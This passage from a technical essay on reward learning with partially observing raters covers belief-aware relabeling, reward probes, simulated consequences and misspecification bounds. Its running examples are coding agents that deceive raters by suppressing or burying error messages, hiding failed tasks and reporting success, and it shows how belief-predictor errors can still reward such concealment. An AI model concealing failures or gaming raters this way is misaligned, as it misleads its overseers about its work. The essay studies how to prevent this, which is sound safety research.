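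A more cautious version of reversal can fail here. Of the 220 flagged labels, 140 are wrong, so a developer might set the error probability ε to 64% for flagged labels and to 7.7% for the others, where 60 of 780 are wrong. These probabilities are calibrated over the thousand pairs. Yet if the reward model learns about hidden failures only from the pairs that contain them, the best fit has raters preferring the hidden failure 64% of the time. This happens because the 60 unflagged wrong labels push the model strongly toward preferring the hidden failure, while the 140 flagged ones push it only weakly away. The developer would have to estimate ε separately for hidden failures to notice that all those labels are wrong.

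### Attributing the label to the believed episode

Re-attribution doesn't treat the fooled rater's label as an error. It puts the predicted belief into the belief-based choice model, so that training compares the episodes as they looked to the rater. Because the predictor gives probabilities for several possible beliefs, the formula averages over them:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ P(b) · σ( β · ( E_b[G | A] − E_b[G | B] ) )

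Here b is a belief the rater may have held, P(b) is its predicted probability, and E_b[G | A] is the return that someone with that belief would expect from episode A. Training then fits the returns G that best explain the labels. The predictor should not take the label as input, because the formula already uses it.

The developer has to apply the sigmoid to each possible belief before averaging. Suppose the predictor says the rater is equally likely to be trusting, and put the probability of a hidden failure at 10%, or suspicious, and put it at 90%. With the values used earlier, a trusting rater prefers the quiet log to a visible error 99% of the time and a suspicious rater does so 40% of the time, for an average of 69%. If the developer averaged the two beliefs to 50% first, the predicted rate would be 88%.

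Suppose the fooled raters in the thousand pairs thought the agent had stopped after installing the drivers, and the rejected episode in each of their pairs contained a visible error. Their 200 labels are then correct evidence that stopping is better than a visible error. They are no longer evidence for hidden failures, but they aren't evidence against them either. To get evidence against hidden failures, the developer needs records from raters who thought a hidden failure was possible.

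Those raters don't have to see the hidden failure. Suppose the trusting and suspicious raters share the same values, and their comparisons with other logs show that they value the quiet log at 0.4 and −4.4 points. If s is the value of stopping and h the value of a hidden failure, then

0.9s + 0.1h = 0.4

0.1s + 0.9h = −4.4

The only solution is s = 1 and h = −5, the true values. Neither rater knew what had happened, but their combined choices are enough to work out how much they dislike a hidden failure. Dropping or reversing labels can't recover this. The calculation depends on knowing how suspicious each rater was, so a predictor that gives everyone the same 50% would be useless for it.

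### What known beliefs leave undetermined

Even if we know raters' beliefs exactly, we can't always determine the true returns. Lang and colleagues describe the remaining ambiguity using a matrix of beliefs, B, with a row for each observation and a column for each possible episode. Each entry is the probability the rater gives that episode after seeing that observation. Multiplying B by the vector of true returns, G, gives the return the rater expects after each observation.

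Now suppose some change to the returns, G′, averages to zero under every row of the table. Adding it to G changes what the episodes are worth without changing how any observation looks, so the rater's choices stay the same. Mathematicians call the set of all such changes the kernel of B, or ker B. Lang and colleagues also require that returns come from adding up rewards for the situations the agent passes through, which rules out some changes. They write the set of returns that meet this condition as im Γ. Their theorem is that returns G̃ fit all of the rater's choices exactly when

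G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ is in both ker B and im Γ

As with full observation, the constant c doesn't matter. Lang and colleagues call the set of possible G′ the ambiguity. If this set contains only zero, we can learn as much from comparisons as if the rater saw everything. Otherwise, we can't determine which returns are right, even with unlimited comparisons.

The CUDA example has an ambiguity of this kind. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose a rater who sees a success thinks the two cases are equally likely. The rater's choices then determine only the average value of a success, 11 points. They fit equally well if a success is worth 11 points either way, or 1 point with normal logging and 21 with errors suppressed. With a 50% chance of success, the second set of values makes suppression worth 8 points on average and normal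 logging −1.5, so training would lead the agent to suppress errors even if the rater's beliefs were modeled perfectly.

Lang and colleagues also tried belief-aware learning with their simulated rater. In each of four cases, they trained once using the rater's beliefs and once without them.

| Case | Policy when training ignores beliefs | Policy when training uses beliefs | Truly best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
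| CUDA succeeds half the time; rater gives a hidden failure 50% | Suppress errors | Suppress errors | Log errors |
| CUDA succeeds 10% of the time; rater gives a hidden failure 90% | Log errors | Stop after the drivers | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy; rater 90% sure that a quiet log means the agent skipped it | Install with a long log | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy; rater 90% sure that a quiet log means success | Skip NumPy | Install quietly | Install quietly |

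Using beliefs gave the best policy in three of the four cases. The ambiguity explains the failure in the first case. It was also present in the second, where Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck. The theory guarantees only the two NumPy results, because only those cases have no ambiguity.

The experiment helps check the mathematics, but the program knew the simulated rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues also give an example in which some returns that fit the choices lead to worse policies than ignoring beliefs would. Re-attribution can therefore do harm if the developer picks arbitrarily among the returns that fit. Lang and colleagues' proof that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the returns applies only where there is no ambiguity.

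### From lists of features to a reward probe

Lang and Forré avoid the need for such a table by describing beliefs as lists of features. If t is how strongly a feature is present in an episode, b is how strongly the rater believes it is present, and v is how much the rater values it, then

True return = Σ v · t

Return as it looks to the rater = Σ v · b

The developer works out v from the rater's judgments and beliefs, then applies it to the true features. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a reviewer who misses a security vulnerability. The table simplifies their example and uses invented scores.

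| Code | What it contains | What the reviewer believes | Reviewer's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First program | Works, vulnerable | Works | 4 |
| Second program | Works, simple | Works, simple | 5 |
| Third program | Works, vulnerable | Works, vulnerable | −2 |

The developer can infer from the scores and beliefs that working code is worth 4 points, simplicity 1 and a vulnerability −6. The first program is therefore worth −2, although the reviewer gave it 4. This inference depends on the third program, the only one that the reviewer believed had a vulnerability. Without it, the scores would fit any value for vulnerabilities, including a positive one.

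More generally, a developer can recover the return of every episode if each episode's true features are a weighted sum of the features that raters believed they saw in various observations. This condition is enough to make the belief model what Lang and Forré call complete, meaning that it leaves no ambiguity. It allows raters to miss a problem often, as long as they sometimes notice it. A planted defect that is easy to see can therefore contribute something to training that even many well-hidden ones can't.

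Assumptions about values can also remove ambiguity. In another of their examples, a hand presses a button on a two-by-two grid, but the rater sees the grid from the side and can't tell the top row from the bottom. The rater's judgments can't rule out a reward of 1 for a press in one position and −1 for the same press in its mirror image, because the two cancel out. The developer can rule this out if they can assume that the rater doesn't care about orientation.

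#### Belief model covering

The developer usually doesn't know which features a rater thinks in. Lang and Forré show that a different list will do if it covers the rater's. This means that whatever the rater's values are, the developer can find values for the substitute features that reproduce both the true return of every episode and the apparent return of every observation:

Σ v̂ · t̂ = Σ v · t for every episode

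Σ v̂ · b̂ = Σ v · b for every observation

The symbols with hats belong to the developer's list. Suppose a rater cares only about how many packages an agent installed. A developer who tracks CUDA and NumPy separately can account for this rater's preferences by giving both the same value. But if the developer tracks only the total, they can't account for a rater who cares more about CUDA.

If the substitute list covers the rater's features and leaves no ambiguity, any values that fit the rater's judgments give the right returns. A longer list can cover the rater's features more easily, but it also has more values to determine, so the ambiguity is at least as large as with the rater's own features.

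#### Training on one model and scoring with another

Lang and Forré propose using the internal activations of language models as the substitute features. Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes text. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a capable model that can read the full episode, and use its activations as t̂.
2. Make a second version of the model that understands the observation only as well as the rater does, and use its activations as b̂.
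3. Fit a reward probe, a list of values v̂ that turns activations into a score, so that the second model's activations reproduce the rater's judgments of the observations.
4. Attach the same probe to the capable model's activations on full episodes, and train the agent on the resulting scores.

In the robot case from the beginning, the second model would represent a video of the hand as "grasping the ball", and the probe would learn to reward that representation. The probe would give no reward when attached to the capable model, which correctly represents the hand as only being in front of the ball.

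The second step is the hardest, and Lang and Forré call it the most speculative. If the rater only lacks information, the developer can use the same model for both steps and show it only what the rater saw. Training the reward model is then almost ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model receives the rater's extract during training and the full log when scoring. This seems the easiest version to try on agent logs, although it assumes that the rater understands the extract as well as the model does.

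For raters who misunderstand what they see, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it, or using an earlier and less capable stage of its training. These options may not work, because weaker models didn't necessarily make human mistakes in the violin experiment, and a prompt may change a model's answers without changing its activations. Lang and Forré cite evidence that activations can reveal whether a statement is true even when the model's answer is false. If a prompted model still represents the bug that the rater missed, the probe will associate the bug with the rater's approval, as ordinary training does. In favor of these options, they cite a finding that the activations of Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, can predict people's brain activity during the same tasks.

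The transfer in the fourth step is also untested. The same linear translation must turn the capable model's activations into the true features and the second model's activations into the rater's beliefs. Research with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features people can interpret, gives some support for the translation to true features. The translation to the rater's beliefs depends on how well the second model imitates the rater.

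Another gap appears when raters compare episodes instead of scoring them, because comparisons reveal only differences between scores. In the table of programs, comparisons would still show that simplicity is worth 1 point and a vulnerability −6, but not what working code is worth, because the reviewer believed that all three programs worked. A probe trained on those comparisons could give the wrong score to a program that doesn't work. Lang and Forré prove that the problem disappears if the total strength of the features is always the same, but a language model's activations don't normally meet that condition.

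No later experiment seems to have carried out the whole procedure. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) comes closest, since it learns a reward from comparisons between beliefs instead of raw observations. But it computes those beliefs from a learned model of how the environment works, so they estimate what was happening, not what a particular rater thought was happening. It doesn't test whether a model can imitate a rater's misunderstanding.

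A developer with a belief predictor could try a simpler version of the scheme that uses named features, such as "the agent deleted a test". The predictor would supply b, and a check of the full log would supply t. The developer could then test the predicted beliefs directly with questionnaires, which is much harder when the features are activations. However, a list of named features may leave out something raters care about.

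Lang and Forré also suggest training the probe only on cases where the developer models the rater's beliefs correctly. This would be a better use of weights than the one described earlier, because a mistaken rater's label is still useful if the developer knows what the mistake was. The weight should therefore depend on how reliable the prediction of the rater's beliefs is, not on whether the rater was right.

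### Giving raters more information

A developer can avoid much of this by giving raters better information before they judge. For the CUDA agent, the log could show whether each command succeeded, even when the agent has discarded the error message. The developer would then not need a predictor for that particular deception. The developer should usually try this first, but it can't repair existing labels, and people don't have time to read everything in a long episode.

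AI assistance can direct raters' attention. Lang and Forré cite work from 2022 in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, and in the studies they cite, training debaters to be more persuasive made judges better at identifying the truth. A critique can also mislead raters, and it changes their beliefs, so a predictor would also need the critique as input.

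#### Simulating the consequences first

Raters can also judge an episode after seeing what it leads to. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested this with chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution and rely on the chatbot to learn which of three has it. In ordinary RLHF, the shopper rates the conversation immediately, so false promises can earn high ratings. *RLHS* instead has a language model simulate the purchase and its result, such as the television turning out not to have 8K, before the rating is given.

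A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the shoppers and supplied the training preferences. Liang and colleagues then tested the two resulting chatbots with 200 people. Participants rated the advice, learned whether anything they had bought met their needs, rated the advice again and decided whether to return the item.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
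| --- | --- | --- |
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Utility was −1 for a product that didn't meet the need and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. The first ratings were almost the same for both chatbots, even though one gave much more useful advice.

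The simulation can be imperfect, but it must not depend on the chatbot's claims. If the simulator's input includes the chatbot's false claim that the television has 8K, and the simulator treats it as true, the claim will still earn a good rating. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's input.

The human study is strong evidence that the second chatbot gave better advice. It doesn't show that training on real people's ratings would work as well, because the training labels came from a model. Participants who bought nothing also got no further information, so they couldn't find out if they had wrongly rejected a good product. For software agents, a developer might be able to observe the real consequences instead of simulating them, for example by starting a program that needs CUDA or restoring a deleted test. This would expose many hidden failures,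 but it wouldn't catch an agent that copied private files and left everything working.

#### Buying some fully informed labels

Lang and colleagues suggest mixing cheap labels based on partial observations with expensive ones from raters who see everything. In the thousand pairs, the developer could find the hidden failures in the full logs, discard the 200 misinformed labels and pay for 50 informed ones. If the raters have the values from the CUDA example and compare each hidden failure with a visible one, they would prefer the visible failure in about 37 of the 50 comparisons. That is enough to show what raters prefer without knowing what anyone had believed.

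Informed labels can also resolve ambiguity that remains after re-attribution. For example, suppose two successful CUDA installations are either worth 11 points each, or worth 21 for the one with suppression and 1 for the other. A rater who sees how the agent handled errors would choose each equally often in the first case, and would almost always choose the one with suppression in the second. Ten such comparisons would be enough to tell which case holds. The developer should spend the budget where predicted beliefs leave returns undetermined, which may not be where raters make the most mistakes.

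### When a developer may override a rater

All of these corrections raise the question of what entitles a developer to depart from a rater's judgment. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about some fact or about a community's views, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. OpenAI's InstructGPT project gave annotators the first role. Its designers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used agreement with their own labels to select annotators.

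If raters only apply the designers' judgments to more episodes, the designers can overrule them freely, and predicted beliefs just help find labels to check. If raters provide evidence of their own, designers need a reason to discount what they say, and a false belief about the episode is a good reason. For example, a reviewer who never saw an error message is unreliable on whether the installation worked, but may still be an excellent judge of how much concealment matters.

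Authority is harder to set aside. In Coyne's account, representatives' decisions count because of who made them, not because they are correct. Coyne doesn't discuss raters who misread an episode, but re-attribution arguably respects their authority better than dropping or reversing their labels, since it keeps their judgment of the episode they had in mind and changes only the facts. One could object that the raters decided about a particular pair and never agreed to let a program restate their decision. I find the first argument stronger when the developer has recorded the rater's belief, and much weaker when a model has guessed it.

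A wrong guess about what a rater believed can make a disagreement look like a misunderstanding, as with the rater who knowingly approved of deleting an obsolete test. Correcting the label then replaces the rater's values with the developer's, while the data still appear to come from the rater. Coyne warns of a similar problem when companies present annotators as independent but keep control over them, which can make the companies seem less responsible for harm.

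Coyne recommends separating the parts of an annotation task and deciding what role annotators should have in each. For agent episodes, the natural parts are judging what happened and judging how good it was. A developer with the full log often knows more than the rater about what happened, but that gives the developer no extra authority to judge how good it was. The safest way to override a label is therefore to show the rater the missing facts and ask again. Doing this for a random sample of re-attributed labels would show how often raters stand by choices that the predictor had explained as mistakes.

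## How errors in predicted beliefs bias the learned reward

Any correction that relies on predicted beliefs passes the predictor's mistakes on to the reward model. The damage depends on both the size of the mistake and how sure the rater was. If a rater was nearly certain, an error of five percentage points in the predicted belief can do more harm than making no correction.

### One hidden failure and five assumed beliefs

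A coding agent fails at a task, hides the failure, and reports that it has finished. A rater compares this episode with one in which an agent admits that it couldn't do the task. The rater values a success at 2 points, a hidden failure at −2, and the admission at 0. The rater is 90% sure that the first agent succeeded, and so expects that episode to be worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6 points. With β at 1, the rater prefers it to the admission 83% of the time.

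The developer knows from other comparisons that a success is worth 2, and can work back from the 83% to the apparent value of 1.6. To find the value f of a hidden failure, the developer also needs the rater's belief. If the predictor estimates that the rater gave success a probability of b, then

b · 2 + (1 − b) · f = 1.6, so f = (1.6 − 2b) / (1 − b)

| Predicted probability that the rater gave to success | Inferred value of a hidden failure | Error in points |
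| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.6 | 3.6 too high |
| 50% | 1.2 | 3.2 too high |
| 80% | 0 | 2 too high |
| 90% (correct) | −2 | 0 |
| 95% | −6 | 4 too low |

The top row is the same as ordinary training, which treats the rater as having known about the failure.

If a predictor overestimates what the rater knew, as one with the curse of knowledge does, the agent is still rewarded for hiding failures. At a prediction of 50%, the correction has little effect, and a hidden failure still earns 1.2 points. Any prediction below 80% gives a hidden failure a higher reward than an honest admission, so the agent still learns deceptive inflation.

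Overstating how thoroughly the agent fooled the rater exaggerates the penalty, which can make the agent too cautious. For example, an agent might face a task that it would complete 70% of the time, where no one could notice a failure. Attempting the task is worth 0.8 points on average. If training values a hidden failure at −6, the attempt appears to be worth −0.4, and the agent learns to decline.

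In this example, correcting the label gives a value closer to the true one than leaving it alone whenever b is between 0 and about 0.947. But over most of that range the agent still learns to hide failures, because the inferred value doesn't fall below zero until b passes 0.8.

### Why confident raters are hard to learn from

If B is the rater's real probability of success, the error in the inferred value is

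Error = 4 · (B − b) / (1 − b)

The 4 is the gap between a success and a hidden failure. Most of the error comes from dividing by 1 − b, which is small when the rater is nearly certain. For the rater who was 90% sure, a prediction five percentage points too high changes the learned value by 4 points, and one five percentage points too low changes it by 1.3. For a rater who was 50% sure, a prediction five percentage points too high changes it by only 0.4.

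The same division magnifies sampling noise. Suppose a developer knows the raters' beliefs exactly and wants to estimate the value of a hidden failure with a standard error of half a point. This would take about 2,900 comparisons from raters who were 90% sure of success, but only 64 from raters who were 50% sure. Raters who trusted the report were mostly judging a success, so their labels contain little information about failures.

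Lang and colleagues prove a general result about errors of this kind. In their theorem, the developer uses a slightly wrong version of the rater's belief matrix, B + Δ instead of B, and picks the returns G̃ whose appearance under that matrix best matches the rater's choices. If the size of Δ is at most ρ, then

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q(X, Y), where Q(X, Y) = XY · (12XY² + 1)

The double bars denote size, which for a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Y is the size of B, and X is the size of (BᵀB)⁻¹. X is large when very different returns would look almost the same to the rater. Both are measured only over returns that are sums of the rewards in an episode.

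The theorem requires that the rater's beliefs leave no ambiguity and that ρ be no larger than the smaller of Y and −Y + √(Y² + 1/(2X)). It also assumes unlimited comparisons and a correct choice formula. Under these conditions, it limits the error in every policy's estimated value, so the policy that training selects can fall short of the best one by at most twice that limit.

Lang and colleagues give a simpler version for cases where B has an inverse, which fits the example. Suppose the rater also judges a report with proof that the task succeeded. The belief matrix and its inverse are then as follows, without the admission, which has a value of 0 and affects nothing.

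| Observation | Belief in success | Belief in hidden failure | Inverse: weight on verified report | Inverse: weight on unverified report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verified report | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unverified report | 0.9 | 0.1 | −9 | 10 |

The bottom row of the inverse is the recipe for valuing a hidden failure: ten times the apparent value of the unverified report, minus nine times that of the verified one. The 10 is 1 / (1 − 0.9), the magnification from before. In the simpler version, ρ can be at most 1 / (2‖B⁻¹‖), and the error in any policy's value is at most

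2 · ρ · ‖B‖ · ‖G‖ · ‖B⁻¹‖²

Here that condition holds if the prediction is within about 2.6 percentage points of the rater's actual 90%. A prediction of 91% meets it, and the theorem then limits the error to about 20 points, while the actual error is 0.44. If the rater was 50% sure, the prediction can be off by up to about 15 percentage points.

So the theorem guarantees that errors in the reward shrink to zero as the predicted beliefs improve, but the guarantee is too loose to certify a predictor. As the rater approaches complete certainty, the inverse grows without limit. At 100% certainty, the unverified report contains no information about hidden failures, and the theorem excludes the case as ambiguous.

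### Random errors and flattened raters

Errors in the predicted beliefs bias the learned reward even when they average to zero. Suppose the rater is always 90% sure, but the predictor gives 85% for half of the records and 95% for the other half. The average prediction is correct, yet the single value that best fits all the choices is about −1.15 instead of −2. Records with a prediction of 85% put three times as much weight on the hidden failure as those with 95%, so they dominate the fit. Adding more records with the same kind of noise won't remove the bias. A closely related effect occurs in regression, where noise in an explanatory variable usually makes its influence look weaker than it is.

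The error is much smaller in the reverse case, where the rater's confidence varies between 85% and 95% but the predictor always gives 90%. The inferred value is then −2.13, when the true value is −2. A predictor that can't tell whether the rater's confidence was 85% or 95% therefore causes less error by giving the average than by guessing. Reporting that the two are equally likely is better still, because the averaging formula for re-attribution then recovers −2 exactly.

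Predicting the average belief for every rater is dangerous when raters' beliefs differ a lot. Suppose two raters have the same values, but one is 99% sure that the task succeeded and the other is 30% sure. If the predictor gives 90% for both, the developer will conclude that the trusting rater values a hidden failure at 1.6 points and the suspicious one at −26. The raters disagree only about what happened, but in the corrected data they seem to disagree enormously about values. The developer might then discard the suspicious rater as an outlier, even though that rater's labels are the best evidence about hidden failures.

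Language models seem prone to this mistake, since Peng and colleagues' digital twins were too much alike.

### Errors tied to a kind of episode

The most harmful errors are probably those that correlate with a feature of the episode, because the agent can learn to produce that feature. Suppose the agent can hide a failure by discarding the error message or by burying it in a long log. In both cases, raters end up 90% sure that the task succeeded. The predictor gets this right for discarded messages, but it predicts 50% for buried ones because it overestimates how carefully raters read.

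| What the agent does after failing | True value | Inferred value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Admits the failure | 0 | 0 |
| Discards the error message | −2 | −2 |
| Buries the error message | −2 | 1.2 |

If buried messages make up 5% of the test episodes and the predictor is right about the rest, its average error is only two percentage points. But an agent trained on the inferred values will learn to bury its error messages, since that earns more reward than anything else it can do after failing. Most failures will then end in buried messages, where the predictor is off by 40 points. This happens even if the agent has no information about the predictor's errors, because reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that scores well, including behavior that scores well only because the predictor is wrong.

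Purely random errors cause the same problem when the agent has many options. Suppose there are 100 ways to hide a failure, all truly worth −2, and the inferred values scatter around −2 with a standard deviation of one point. The highest inferred value will be about 0.5 on average, which is again higher than the value of an honest admission. With 20 ways, the highest would be about −0.1. A more capable agent has more ways to hide a failure, so the same predictor becomes less safe as the agent improves.

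Many RLHF systems penalize the agent for moving far from its earlier behavior, which limits this drift. The penalty won't help much if the agent already hides some of its errors.

### How wrong a model of people can be

Several theorists have studied the more general question of how accurate a model of human behavior must be before we can trust the values inferred from it. Their work is mostly on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their actions, so their theorems don't automatically apply to comparisons between episodes.

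Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when actions can vary continuously, any recorded set of actions could have come from a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose values are far from the inferred ones. Their example can be restated as someone choosing a number between 0 and 1. The person likes numbers near 0 but is overwhelmingly drawn to a tiny interval around 0.7, which is so narrow that it hardly affects the person's overall behavior. When the person picks 0.7, a program wrongly infers a liking for high numbers.

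Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk would have to occur in exactly the situations the data cover. This is less reassuring in RLHF, where training favors episodes that raters approve of and so can shift the data toward whatever quirks raters have.

They also prove a more hopeful result:

Expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) · D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's. The number c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the inferred values move away from the best ones. The result requires that c be above zero and that the data determine a single best reward.

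Even with this bound, an almost perfect model of the rater's choices can have a badly wrong reward. In the hidden failure example, a predictor that gives 95% implies that an unverified report should win 86% of comparisons, but it actually wins 83%, so D is only 0.0027. Because c is about 0.0003 for values between −6 and −2, the bound still allows a squared error of about 17.6. The actual squared error is 16, from the 4-point mistake in the table.

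Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging. In a grid world where 30% of moves went in an unintended direction, they simulated people who underestimated this risk or cared too much about immediate rewards. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, and trained a program to imitate the group. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. In all the tests, the inferred reward became more accurate as the assumed model came closer to the real behavior, and small modeling errors never produced a badly wrong reward.

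However, each task had only one unknown number, such as the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad. One value can therefore hardly compensate for another, as it does when a rater can't tell a success from a hidden failure. The imitation also pooled all ten players, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model is wrong about one unusual person.

### Which mistakes are harmless

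Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions still lead to a correct ranking of policies. In the standard model of noisy choice, a wrong β doesn't change the ranking, because it only scales all the inferred values by the same positive factor.

This holds only if every value is inferred from raters' choices. In the example, suppose the developer assumes that β is 2 when it is really 1. If the value of a success is also inferred from choices, a success gets a value of 1 and a hidden failure gets −1, and the ranking doesn't change. If the developer instead fixes the value of a success at 2, the inferred value of a hidden failure drops to −10. Fixing some values in advance therefore makes an accurate β much more important.

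Mistakes about what people expect their actions to lead to are more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. If a program assumes even slightly wrong probabilities of outcomes, then for some rewards, the reward it learns can be at least 0.5 away from the true one. The same holds for a wrong discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards count.

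Suppose an action turns out well 90% of the time. If we add 100 points to the good outcome and subtract 900 from the bad one, the action's average value stays the same, and so does the person's behavior. But a program that assumes the action turns out well 91% of the time calculates a gain of 10 points. Multiplying both changes by the same factor multiplies this error too, so it can be as large as we like.

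In the hidden failure example, knowing that a success is worth 2 rules out such trades. Skalse and Abate likewise suggest that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still among those allowed. One way to restrict them would be to measure a few values with fully informed raters.

Their 2024 paper also criticizes Hong and colleagues for comparing rewards by their numerical distance. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for the same action are almost equal, but they lead to opposite behavior. The criticism is fair, and it matters here because whether an agent hides a failure depends on whether hiding it ranks above admitting it. The negative theorems cover the worst possible case and give little indication of how often a predictor with ordinary errors would produce it, so a developer has to measure that frequency on their own data.

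Some evidence suggests that ignoring people's limitations is usually worse than modeling them imperfectly. *Human irrationality (2021)* reports simulations in which a program inferred rewards from several kinds of irrational behavior. Its inferences were far less accurate when it wrongly assumed ordinary noisy choice than when it was given the type of irrationality. In one case, a simulated person who could look only a few steps ahead went to a poor reward nearby, unaware of a better one farther away. The program inferred that the poor reward was nearly as good as the better one. Ordinary RLHF makes the same kind of error when a rater never saw the failure.

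The harm also depends on the direction of the mistake. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference (2021)* describes a shopper who can't judge a cheaper product on its merits and buys one with flashy packaging. A robot learns from the purchase that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the worst case, a wrong assumption about the available options makes a robot learn the opposite of what the person wants. Some mistakes were much less harmful than others, so the paper suggests deliberately erring in the safer direction.

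The safer way to lean when predicting beliefs depends on what the developer fears most. In the example, leaning toward 95% protects against concealment, but leaning toward 85% keeps the inferred value closer to the truth.

### Values and mistakes can trade places

Better predictions of choices can't settle these questions alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is everything that turns wants into actions, including mistakes. What we observe is the resulting behavior, π = p(R). For any behavior and any reward at all, some planner connects them. Three extreme explanations always fit:

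- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always picks the worst option.

The paper argues that preferring simpler explanations does not rule these out, because the extreme ones are among the simplest available. Reversing both the reward and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the sensible one: the person wants the opposite and completely fails to get it. A rater who approved a hidden failure might dislike concealment and have been fooled, or like concealment and have noticed it.

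One objection is that the same argument would imply that physicists can't find laws of nature, since the universe could also be described as a list of everything that happens. Physicists do find laws, and the sensible account of a person might likewise be the simplest way to generate their behavior. The paper's case against that possibility is informal. This objection weakens the claim about extreme explanations, but it does less against the reversed explanation, which differs from the sensible one by two minus signs. Those add almost nothing to the length of a description, and it would be rash to choose between a person's values and their opposite based on so small a difference.

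People get around the problem by assuming that others mostly want ordinary things and make ordinary mistakes. A language model trained on human writing has presumably learned many of the same assumptions, which is a reason to use one to predict beliefs. But a developer can't easily inspect the assumptions inside the model. Recording raters' beliefs lets the developer replace some of them with a weaker assumption, that raters report what they thought fairly honestly.

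### Checks before using corrected data

The simplest check is to rerun the correction with the predicted beliefs moved up and down by the predictor's measured error. In the example, moving the predicted belief of 90% by five points either way gives a hidden failure a value between −0.67 and −6. Admitting the failure ranks higher across that range, so the data are good enough for training the agent not to hide failures. But attempting the task with a 70% chance of success looks worthwhile at one end of the range and not at the other, so the data aren't precise enough to determine whether the agent should attempt it.

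A developer can also test the whole procedure on invented values. The developer assigns these values to raters whose beliefs are on record and generates the choices they would make under the belief-based formula. The developer then hides the recorded beliefs, runs the correction with predicted ones, and checks whether it recovers the invented values. This shows the effect of the predictor's real errors, including combinations that no formula accounts for. It doesn't test whether real raters follow the choice formula.

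The developer can catch a large error cheaply with labels from raters who know all the facts, provided those labels are kept out of training. Suppose a hidden failure's true reward is 2 points lower than an admitted one's. If 50 of these raters compare the two, about 6 should prefer the hidden failure. A reward model that scores the hidden failure 1.2 points higher than the admitted one predicts 38, and one that scores it 6 points lower predicts none.

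The developer should break down the predictor's accuracy by features the agent can control, such as log length, the commands it used and where any error appears. An overall score would hide the problem with buried messages in the example. The developer should also record how confident raters were in each group of episodes. If nearly all of them were sure that the agent had succeeded, even a small error in the predicted beliefs makes the inferred penalty for failure unreliable, and the group needs informed labels.

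Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned rewards carefully and training agents with methods that allow for errors in the reward. It makes sense to read the episodes that score highest under the corrected reward, and those where the corrected and uncorrected rewards disagree most. The developer should repeat this after each round of training, using new episodes with newly recorded beliefs, because the agent may have moved toward cases that the predictor gets wrong.
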